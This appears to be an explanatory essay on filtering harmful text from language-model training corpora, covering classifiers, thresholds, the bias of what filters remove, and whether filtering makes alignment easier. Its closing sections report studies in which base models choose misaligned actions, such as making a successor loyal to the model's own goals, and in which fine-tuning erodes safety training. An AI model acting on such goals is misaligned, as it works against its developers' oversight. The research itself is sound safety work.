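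Word lists match text regardless of its meaning. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search engine for FineWeb, a large public web corpus, and its multilingual successor. They searched part of an educational subset for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". The top five exact matches included an article arguing that Japanese data proved the claim, two pages about court rulings on it, and a blog post that asked whether it was true and answered no. Removing every page with the phrase would have removed the rebuttals too. In the German text, a search for a common insult, roughly "shut your face", returned a joke encyclopaedia, examples from a translation site and text about a band's souvenir mug.

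Word lists are best at catching pornography. Mendu and colleagues applied their prompt to a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The team says the makers of C4 and FineWeb had removed pages with hateful and sexual keywords. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2 per cent of pages in Common Crawl, 0.5 per cent in C4 and 0.9 per cent in FineWeb. Toxic hate and violence was no less common in the filtered corpora, at 0.3 per cent in both, compared with 0.2 per cent in Common Crawl. Word lists miss hateful pages that contain no listed slur, but other filters and differences between the crawls also affect these figures.

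Longer phrases don't solve the problem either. Maini and colleagues compiled lists of harmful phrases to measure how often different harms appear in a corpus. Their suicide and self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", and their defamation list includes "defamation lawsuit". Both phrases seem more likely to appear on a page that offers help or reports news than on a harmful page.

Filters of this kind are fast. The Dolma team's version of C4's cleaning rules took 122 hours of processor time per terabyte, and the team estimated that one rented machine with 192 virtual processors could clean 200 terabytes in five days.

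The next step up is a classifier that learns from labelled examples which words tend to appear in harmful text. Dolma's filters for hate and "not safe for work" content use fastText, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers and averages the lists over the whole text. For a yes-or-no decision, the score is in essence

score = σ(w · v + b)

where v is the average, w and b come from training on labelled examples, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. Averaging discards the order of the words, so "the man threatened the judge" and "the judge threatened the man" get the same score unless the developer adds word pairs as extra features. The training examples matter as well. Dolma's filters learned from the Jigsaw comments, which are short and come from discussion pages on Wikipedia, while much of the web is neither short nor an argument between editors.

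Small neural classifiers usually have between 100 million and 600 million parameters. They process each word in its context, so they can learn to distinguish a quotation in a news report from a threat if their training data contains enough examples of both. For *Apertus*, developers used a multilingual network to convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, then trained a small network for each language to score the embeddings. They had so few toxic examples that they treated any document with a toxicity rating above zero as toxic, whether it contained mild prejudice or incitement.

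A neural classifier also detects only what its training covered. HateBERT, a network trained to detect hate speech, found 29 per cent of the pages that Mendu and colleagues' prompt had labelled toxic. After further training on the team's labels, it found 78 per cent.

A large language model used as a judge is at the top of the scale. It receives the document with written instructions and returns a label, often with a reason. A developer can change the policy by editing the instructions, without collecting new examples, but the model needs much more computing time than a small classifier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 579 hours of graphics-processor time to score a corpus of 1.15 trillion tokens with a neural classifier of 434 million parameters. A 35-billion-parameter model then needed about 13,000 hours to write short comments on 51.4 million documents, or roughly 54 billion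 tokens. That is more than 400 times as much time per token. The true gap is still large but smaller than this, because the classifier skipped many repeated documents and the larger model had to write about 50 tokens for each document.

### Training a small model to copy a large one

Distillation gives developers some of a large model's judgement at a small model's price. A large "teacher" labels a sample of the corpus, and a small "student" learns to predict the labels and then scores everything else. (Google also used distillation for Gemma, but to train a model that writes text, not one that labels it.)

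Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3 million pages with their prompt. They discarded most of the safe pages so that harmful ones would make up enough of the training data, then trained the student model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 pages. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. It gives each page five labels, one for each harm.

The table gives precision first and recall second. The middle column compares the teacher with the human specialists, and the last column compares the student with the teacher.

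| Toxic text in this category | GPT-4o against specialists | HarmFormer against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 73%, 61% | 59%, 44% |
| Ideological harm | 80%, 57% | 64%, 57% |
| Sexual content | 89%, 87% | 92%, 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77%, 77% | 77%, 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 59%, 83% | 88%, 88% |
| Any of the five | 87%, 79% | 88%, 81% |

The student, HarmFormer, did poorly on hate, despite the reassuring figures in the bottom row. It missed more than half of the hateful or violent pages that GPT-4o had found, and GPT-4o had missed about four in ten of those that the specialists labelled. A student's score against its teacher measures how closely it imitates the teacher, so a student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would score 100 per cent. Mendu and colleagues found that most of HarmFormer's false alarms were the same reporting pages that GPT-4o had misclassified.

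They also tested HarmFormer and GPT-4o on a set of short texts that OpenAI had labelled independently. HarmFormer had 64 per cent precision and 84 per cent recall, compared with 72 and 91 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures are more trustworthy than those in the last column, but they are for sentences rather than web pages.

A student classifier can sometimes do better than its teacher. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports on small classifiers for chatbot prompts, tested on 6,361 examples that no teacher had labelled. One student raised false alarms on 3.8 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.8 and 11.5 per cent for the two teachers. The researchers had more trouble with the policy, because its category for harmful advice overlapped with its categories for crimes, so advice on committing fraud could belong to either.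 They recommend rewriting the definitions, since a student can't learn a boundary that the policy leaves unclear.

### A classifier with scores from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues rate text by degree of harm instead of sorting it into separate categories. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of FineWeb pages under written rules, giving each page the highest score that any part of the rules justified.

| Score | Examples from the scoring rules |
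|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe, suitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, casual references to alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild financial or medical advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Prejudiced remarks, non-graphic sexual content, brief mentions of weapons or crimes |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activities |
| 5 | Violent threats, instructions for harmful acts, disclosure of personal information without consent |

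The rules resemble an age rating more than a list of things a model shouldn't learn. Most crime novels contain detailed references to illegal activities, so they could score 4, as could a thorough court report. The labelling model must consider context and tone, but the rules contain no exception for journalism, history or fiction.

The paper describes its training data inconsistently. The abstract says GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples, but the main text says the labeller was GPT-4o-mini. An appendix describes a mix of 30,000 FineWeb pages and 9,000 more toxic examples, a third of them from the forum 4chan and the rest from ToxiGen and Jigsaw. The team added the toxic examples because FineWeb alone contained too little harmful text to train a strong filter.

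They used the labels to train an embedding classifier, a small network that converts a page into an embedding and predicts its score. Since most pages are safe, a classifier could achieve a low average error by calling everything safe. To prevent this, the team multiplied the training penalty on unsafe pages by a factor, set at 100 for the larger classifiers they tried. If the classifier only had to separate safe from unsafe, a page with a true probability p of being unsafe would ideally receive the prediction

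100p / (100p + 1 − p)

With this weighting, the classifier would give a page with a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe a score of about 50 per cent. This raises recall, but it also makes the classifier flag more safe pages as unsafe.

The team's second scorer was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model that applied the same written rules as GPT-4o-mini. Each page's final score was the higher of the two scorers' results, so either scorer could give a page a high score on its own. For each score level, the table shows how many of the pages that GPT-4o-mini scored at or above that level were also scored that high by each method.

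| Method | Recall for scores of 1 or more | Recall for scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 26% |
| Embedding classifier | 77% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of the last two | 95% | 75% |

Taking the higher of the two scores helped, but less than it would have if the two methods made unrelated mistakes. For scores of 3 or more, the embedding classifier missed 32 per cent of pages and Qwen missed 48 per cent. If their errors were independent, about 15 per cent of pages would have been missed by both, but the figure was 25 per cent, so some pages were hard for both.

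The paper doesn't report precision for these tests, but it does report an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. The combined method scored 0.36 for predicting the exact score, compared with 0.41 for the embedding classifier alone. The team accepted more false alarms to keep as much unsafe text as possible out of the pages it treated as clean.

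Other models the team tried as judges made stranger mistakes. An article about robotic sunglasses opened with a joke about the Earth being consumed by fire, and Llama 3.1-8B gave it a 4 for suggesting self-harm and radiation exposure. A smaller Llama gave a 3 to a Canadian rainfall forecast, partly for "financial advice". The smallest Qwen gave a 3 to a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity".

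Maini and colleagues released a larger version of the embedding classifier, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested on a different corpus. Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, rescored 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5. Opus agreed with that score for only 2.7 per cent of them, about 26 documents, and gave 61 per cent a 0 or 1. Typical false alarms were website ownership records, spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. The scoring rules may explain the false alarms on ownership records, which often contain names and addresses. The training mix listed no source code, which may explain the false alarms there.

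The audit relied on another model's judgement and tested the released classifier alone, without Qwen. It covered only documents scored 3 or higher, so it couldn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed. Even so, the result is so poor that a developer should check a sample before deleting documents based on this score. The auditing team used the score to choose documents for added commentary, where a false alarm led only to an unnecessary comment.

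### Two filters in a row

Maini and colleagues ran both of their scorers on the same pages. A cascade saves money by running a cheap filter on everything and sending only the suspicious documents to an expensive one. If N is the number of documents, c₁ and c₂ are the costs per document of the cheap and the expensive filter, and f is the share that the cheap filter passes on, then

total cost = N × (c₁ + f × c₂)

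In this invented example, a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 10 million are harmful. A small classifier costs $10 per million documents and flags 50 million, including 9 million of the harmful ones. A large judge costs $1,000 per million, correctly flags 80 per cent of the harmful documents it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Method | Cost | Harmful documents removed | Harmless documents removed |
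|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | $10,000 | 9 million | 41 million |
| Large judge alone | $1,000,000 | 8 million | 9.9 million |
| Cascade | $60,000 | 7.2 million | 0.41 million |

The cascade costs 6 per cent as much as the judge alone. It removes a document only if the document fails both tests, so it removes far fewer harmless documents but also finds the fewest harmful ones. The judge never receives the million harmful documents that the small classifier missed, so developers usually set the small classifier to send it any doubtful document. Taking the higher of two scores removes a document that fails either test, which catches more harmful documents but also removes more harmless ones.

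Real cascades would do worse than the one in this example, which assumes that the judge is as accurate on the flagged documents as on all the others. Harmless pages that a small classifier wrongly flags, such as reports of hate crimes, are often pages that a large classifier would wrongly flag too.

### How much to remove at once

A filter can remove a website, a document, a passage or a single token. The software for *Dolma* lets developers choose the unit, the method of scoring it, and whether to delete or replace the text. For toxic content on web pages, *Dolma* scored and removed individual sentences.

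Removing only the harmful sentences keeps the rest of the page but can make it misleading. A filter might delete the threat from a court report but keep the prison term, so that a man appears to go to prison for nothing. In a discussion, it might delete an insult and leave the angry reply. Removing the whole document avoids these gaps but loses more good text.

Classifiers also have less context when they score small units of text. Dolma treats each Reddit post and comment as a separate document because its test model did better that way. The filter therefore scores a reply without the post it answers, and the reply alone may not show whether "they should all be shot" refers to people or to photographs.

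Many classifiers accept only about 512 tokens, so the developer must split a long document and combine the scores of the pieces. Touvron and colleagues averaged the scores of the lines, so one vicious paragraph can have little effect on the score of a long page. Maini and colleagues took the highest score of any piece, which makes long documents much more likely to fail the filter. For example, if a harmless novel has 250 pieces and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces, independently of one another, the probability that it flags at least one piece of the novel is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

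The smallest unit that can be filtered is the token. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter out individual tokens to limit what a model learns to do.

### Languages other than English

Most of these tools are weaker outside English. Mendu and colleagues labelled only English pages and warn that their categories miss harms specific to a culture. For example, a page recommending head massages may offend people who consider the head sacred.

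Word lists vary in length between languages. Altemir Marinas and colleagues used a public collection of slurs and other abusive terms that gave them 75 search terms for French, 53 for German and 24 for Italian. The Italian list is presumably less complete than the French one, so a filter built on these lists would be likely to miss more abuse in Italian.

Neural classifiers need labelled examples in each language, or at least a network that can transfer what it learned from one language to another. *Apertus* trained toxicity classifiers for nine of the 1,811 languages in its corpus: Chinese, English and seven other European languages. It applied no toxicity filter outside the 20 languages with the most text. For the remaining 1,791, it kept a random sample of the pages, a third at first and later a tenth, so an abusive page in one of those languages was as likely to be kept as any other.

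## Thresholds, errors and the text that is lost

Once a classifier has scored the documents, the developer has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold removes more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

### One classifier at two settings

The table compares a low and a high threshold for the same classifier on an invented corpus of a billion documents, of which 2 million, or 0.2 per cent, are harmful. About the same share of Llama 2's corpus scored as toxic.

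| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Harmful documents removed | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Harmless documents removed | 9.98 million | 499,000 |
| Precision | about 15% | about 71% |
| Harmful documents left in the corpus | 200,000 | 800,000 |

If h is the harmful share of the corpus, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

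precision = hR / (hR + (1 − h)F)

Precision is so poor at the low threshold because here harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 499 to 1, so 1 per cent of the harmless documents is about five times as many as all the harmful documents.

Moving from the high threshold to the low one removes another 600,000 harmful documents and about 9.5 million harmless ones, or roughly 16 harmless documents for each harmful one. The low threshold is better if leaving one harmful document in the corpus does more damage than losing 16 harmless ones. In total, the low threshold removes 9.98 million harmless documents, which is only 1 per cent of the corpus. Losing them would have little effect on the model if they came evenly from every subject, but it might matter if most of them were about sexual health.

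The right threshold therefore depends on the kind of harm. For child sexual abuse material, the law all but requires very high recall, and developers can accept losing some harmless text. For insults, a high threshold makes more sense. A model trained on a million insults learns little from one more, and the text removed by mistake is likely to include song lyrics, dialect and replies to abuse.

Weapons knowledge is harder to filter, since a single document with a working method could matter more than thousands of insults. This calls for a low threshold, but it will also flag many biology and chemistry papers that the developer wants to keep. One solution is to filter in two stages, with a low threshold for flagging a document and a separate one for removing it. *Deep Ignorance* sends a document to a classifier only if it contains at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, and about 90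 per cent of documents pass without this second check. The filter removes the rest if they score above the classifier's threshold. To reduce false alarms, the researchers trained the classifier on expert-labelled examples that included ordinary biology documents.

### Thresholds that researchers have published

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their thresholds, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and three more on filtered versions of it. They scored the documents with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is, so a threshold of 0.05 removes any document with an estimated probability above 5 per cent.

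They then gave each model the openings of web sentences and generated 25 continuations of each. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Threshold | Documents kept | After toxic openings | After non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The mildest filter kept 85 per cent of the documents and achieved more than half of the total reduction in both columns. But only about 0.6 per cent of C4 scored 0.5 or more, so even this filter mostly removed documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless. C4's word list may already have removed much of the most obvious abuse.

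The strictest filter made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. It did about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1 to 34.9 per cent. Its prediction error, or loss, rose by 34 per cent on the documents most likely to be toxic, which a developer might welcome, but also by 7 per cent on those least likely to be toxic. Human raters still found its writing about as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

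Filtering harmed the model's predictions more for text about or by some groups than others. Without filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, the unfiltered model did best on text about Hispanic Americans, but filtering harmed predictions for that text the most. The unfiltered model already did worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, and filtering widened the gap.

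Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people rate each continuation. The human toxicity ratings fell along with the automatic scores, so the filtering did reduce toxicity. After the strongest measures, however, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective API still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. When the model was trained with the strictest filter, 30.2 per cent of its continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the threshold to improve the automatic score could remove mentions of gay people without making the model any less abusive.

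The automatic scores were also misleading about dialect. After the strictest filtering, the model still appeared more likely to produce toxic text when the opening was in African American English, at 22 per cent compared with 14 per cent for the other dialect. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both. Perspective API's errors may therefore have affected the filtering and the test of whether it had worked. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and researchers will then be unable to repeat the experiment with the same scorer.

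Some researchers deliberately accept many false alarms to miss less of the text they want to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tested how text about AI affects a model's behaviour, used a word list to try to remove almost all discussion of AI. The list flagged 9.30 per cent of the pre-training data. The researchers say that the method is probably unsuitable for production models. Their filtered models still had similar scores on general ability tests, so a crude filter doesn't always do obvious damage.

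In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping related subjects such as biology. They normally used the threshold with the best F1 score, but also tried thresholds that removed from 3 to 50 per cent of all tokens. Very aggressive filtering can work for a large enough model, because it removes almost all the medical text and the model can still learn the other subjects from what is left, even though much of that text is removed too. But the more text the filter removed, the worse the models did in those other subjects too.

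In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered web text eventually gave better results than several filtered versions, but only with a large enough model and enough training. This suggests that a developer with a lot of computing power should worry more about losing harmless text by mistake, because a large model can learn something even from rather poor pages. The result doesn't show that harmful text is useful, since the filters selected for language, repetition and quality.

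### Early evidence on whose text disappears

The word list used for C4 came from a search engine, where it kept rude words out of suggested searches. The filter removed any page that contained a word on the list, such as "sex". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) grouped 100,000 of the removed pages by topic in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Only 31 per cent were in largely sexual groups. Other groups were about science, medicine, law and politics.

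The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22 per cent of those containing "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those containing "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships.

They also estimated the dialect of each page. The filter had removed 42 per cent of pages in African American English and 32 per cent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent in White-aligned English. The program that assigned the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have mistaken some informal or explicit writing for a dialect. Even so, it classified only 0.07 per cent of the pages left in C4 as African American English, which was already scarce before filtering.

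Xu, Pathak and colleagues found a similar problem in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), though they did not filter a corpus. They fine-tuned an existing model on non-toxic comments or used a toxicity classifier to steer its output. One steering method multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects.

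Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that these methods rely on. People who don't know African American English often label it as toxic by mistake. Much abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A corpus filter trained on similar comments could make the same mistakes.

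### Seven filters on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier's *What Are They Filtering Out?* includes an experiment as well as the survey of developers' reports. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl. A program found people's names in the text and matched them to Wikipedia pages, then to a database of 10.8 million people that lists details such as gender, birthplace and ethnic minority. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people the program could identify.

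They sorted the people into Western men, Western women, post-colonial men and post-colonial women. The post-colonial groups included minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They then ran seven filters and measured the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
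| Shutterstock word list, mostly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list, mostly slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, threshold 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
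| Quality filter based on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The Shutterstock list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. The other filters for harmful text also tended to remove more mentions of women than of men of the same origin, although Perspective API treated mentions of post-colonial men and women alike. Perspective API's gap between Western women and men was only about four mentions per sample, too few to mean much. Dolma's classifier and profanity-check had much larger gaps, removing mentions of Western women at three to four times the rate for Western men.

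Some of the difference reflects what the pages contained. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harmful-text filters removed, but it wasn't among the five most common in the full sample. A filter that removes pornography will remove more mentions of women than of men if the pornography names more women. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but the removal still changes how often women appear in the corpus and in what roles.

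Other removals look like mistakes. The Shutterstock list's most frequent match was "dick", which is also a man's name, so the filter may have removed text about some Western men because they were named Dick. The second most frequent match on the Hatebase list was "married to", a phrase more typical of biographies than of hate speech.

The classifiers also differed in what they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 per cent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, so a developer who replaces one with the other changes which text is removed as well as how much.

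The quality filters removed far more of every group, and more men than women. They were also poor at finding harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15 per cent of all sentences but less than 10 per cent of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based filter removed 45 per cent of all sentences and about 31 per cent of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore slightly raised the proportion of flagged sentences in the corpus.

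Quality filters for images can exclude some groups more than others, too. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a filter that keeps images whose captions match them well. It found that the filter was more likely to exclude data linked to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and that it favoured data from Western countries.

A filter can remove more text about one group because the group appears in more harmful text, or because the filter makes more mistakes about that group. To tell these apart, someone has to read what the filter flagged. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5 per cent of those flagged by a filter. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how to examine a wart by scraping off some skin. The researchers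 deliberately chose many sentences on which filters and chatbot guardrails disagreed, so the figure isn't a fair estimate of the filters' usual precision. Agreement between the two students, corrected for chance, was also only moderate.

For a larger comparison, Stranisci and colleagues collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. These are shares of sentences already flagged, so they don't mean that the list would remove three-quarters of all text about transgender people. The Hatebase list flagged a smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5 per cent) than of those that mentioned cisgender people (5.7 per cent), probably because it contains few words used about transgender people.

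### Restoring the balance after filtering

OpenAI measured this kind of side effect in its image generator DALL·E 2 and tried to correct it. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual pictures out of hundreds of millions of captioned images. It set a low threshold for removal and lost about 5 per cent of the data, most of which didn't break its rules. OpenAI reasoned that a developer can teach a model more later but can't easily make it forget.

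To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent material. But when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men. The unfiltered version also drew more men than women, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often and that the classifiers might also be biased.

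The captions supported this explanation, since filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 per cent and of "man" by 6 per cent. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9 per cent, which seems small next to the change in the pictures of chief executives. OpenAI doesn't give counts for those pictures, so it is hard to say how much the model exaggerated the shift in its data.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a dataset is half images of cats and half images of dogs, and a filter removes 50 per cent of the cats and 75 per cent of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining images are then of cats. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

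OpenAI didn't want to choose every category by hand, so it trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, using equal samples of both. The weight for each image was

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image an 80 per cent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI chose a simple classifier that could learn only broad categories, because a perfect one would have reproduced the filter's decisions and given every surviving image the same weight, so the weights would have corrected nothing.

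The new weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" to about 1 per cent in either direction. After further training with these weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had found bias.

The same method could work for text, but it can only repeat text that the filter has kept. Suppose a word list removes most personal writing by gay people and keeps news reports about marriage law. Giving the news reports more weight would restore the word "gay" to its old frequency, but not the personal writing.

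For its next image generator, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexual images and hateful imagery. The change gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating images of women.

### The limits of judging one document at a time

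Removing whole documents discards more good text than removing only the harmful parts. Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by training models with 521 million parameters on text filtered by document or by token. For the same loss of medical knowledge, the models trained on token-filtered text kept more of their ability in biology.

Short passages can also teach a model more than a document's overall score suggests. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on documents selected for being in English. Some contained a few words of French, and the model picked up some basic French from them, even though a language filter would have correctly labeled each document as English. Small pieces of dangerous information could also add up, though this example doesn't show how many a model would need.

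Scoring documents one at a time also doesn't show how a filter changes the corpus as a whole. Removing one page in African American English by mistake makes almost no difference, but removing 42 per cent of such pages does. To find such errors, the developer has to compare the corpus before and after filtering, as OpenAI did with its captions.

Classifiers judge a document's topic, which is only a rough guide to what a model will learn from it. Rathi and Radford warn that some text may improve a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of that subject, so a topic classifier would miss it. Similarly, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that training data can pass a content screen and still make a model misaligned.

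## What it would mean for filtering to make alignment easier

A filter costs a developer some good text, so the developer needs to gain something in return. One possible gain is easier alignment, which means less work to make the model behave as its developer intends. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A base model reproduces the kinds of text it learned from.
2. A filter can remove enough harmful text to change what the model reproduces.
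3. Post-training mostly suppresses harmful behaviour without erasing it.
4. A model with less to suppress therefore needs less post-training, or stays safe for longer.

### What a base model picks up from its corpus

The first premise follows almost directly from how pre-training works, and it also has experimental support. *Alignment Pretraining* compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with and without most of the text about AI. It tested the base models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developer's goals or to the model's own. On scenarios based on articles, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On those based on textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent.

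The link between text and behaviour is weaker than this suggests, though. When the team added invented documents about misbehaving AI systems, equal to about 1 per cent of the corpus, misaligned choices rose only from 45 to 51 per cent on the article questions and stayed at 40 per cent on the textbook questions. Behaviour also depends on the prompt, since a racist opening can produce a racist continuation even from a model that saw little racism in training.

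A filter may have to discard a lot of other text to remove enough harmful text. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried roughly halved toxic continuations of toxic prompts, but it discarded 78 per cent of the documents. In a large dataset, even a filter that catches most harmful text can leave a lot behind. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and about 0.2 per cent of the documents scored as toxic. If those documents were of average length, they contained about 4 billion tokens. A filter that removed 90 per cent of this text would leave about 400 million tokens, or as much text as some 4,000 novels.

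In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford concede that dual-use text is hard to filter well. They still consider filtering the safer option because they think post-training safeguards are too weak.

### What preference training changes inside a model

To find out what post-training does to harmful behaviour, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Each of its 24 layers has a block of 4,096 units called neurons. The block adds the following to the model's internal state:

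output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + ... + mₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is a list of numbers, fixed once training ends, that makes some words more likely and others less. The number mᵢ measures how strongly the current text activates neuron i.

Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then searched for neurons whose output vector v pointed in the same direction as the classifier's. One neuron promoted swear words, and another promoted words such as "idiots" and "stupid". On prompts that usually provoke very toxic text, subtracting the first neuron's vector from the last layer reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

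The team then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, and their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Instead, the values of m fell because many tiny changes across the layers kept the model's internal state away from the regions that activated those neurons. When the researchers reactivated the vectors, the model produced toxic language again.

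Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, corrected part of this account. In four models, they set only the toxic neurons to the activation levels that DPO had produced. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488. Across the four models, changing the toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the neurons, a little over half of them away from toxicity and the others towards it. The vectors themselves again barely moved, so DPO did suppress toxicity without erasing it, but mainly through these small shifts.

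Later evidence comes from models' behaviour. Maini and colleagues gave 1.7-billion-parameter models ordinary safety training, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. The attack success rate for the model pre-trained on raw web text nearly quadrupled to 38.8 per cent. (The paper describes the rate before this fine-tuning as near zero, but a near-quadrupling implies about 10 per cent.) Maths problems don't teach a model to help with crimes, so it had presumably kept that ability through safety training and lost some of its tendency to refuse during the fine-tuning.

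Differences from pre-training can also survive a lot of post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* gave all its models the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a model that had also learned from invented documents about well-behaved AI systems. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) starts from such results. It describes safety from post-training alone as potentially "shallow and fragile" and proposes inserting reflections about safety into the pre-training text.

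Suppression may be good enough. Touvron and colleagues reduced the toxic output of their largest Llama 2 model from 24.6 per cent of test responses to 0.01 per cent. If a company keeps a model's parameters private and controls all further training, users may rarely encounter the suppressed behaviour, although some will try to bring it out with clever prompts. The difference between suppressing and erasing matters much more for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune. The studies of neurons also cover only DPO and toxicity, in models with at most 8 billion parameters, so they may not describe everything that a large developer's post-training does.

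### Does less to suppress mean less work?

The last premise seems intuitive because if a base model gives harmful answers to 20 per cent of requests instead of 40, post-training has fewer answers to change. The best support comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out dangerous knowledge gave protection that was hard to undo.

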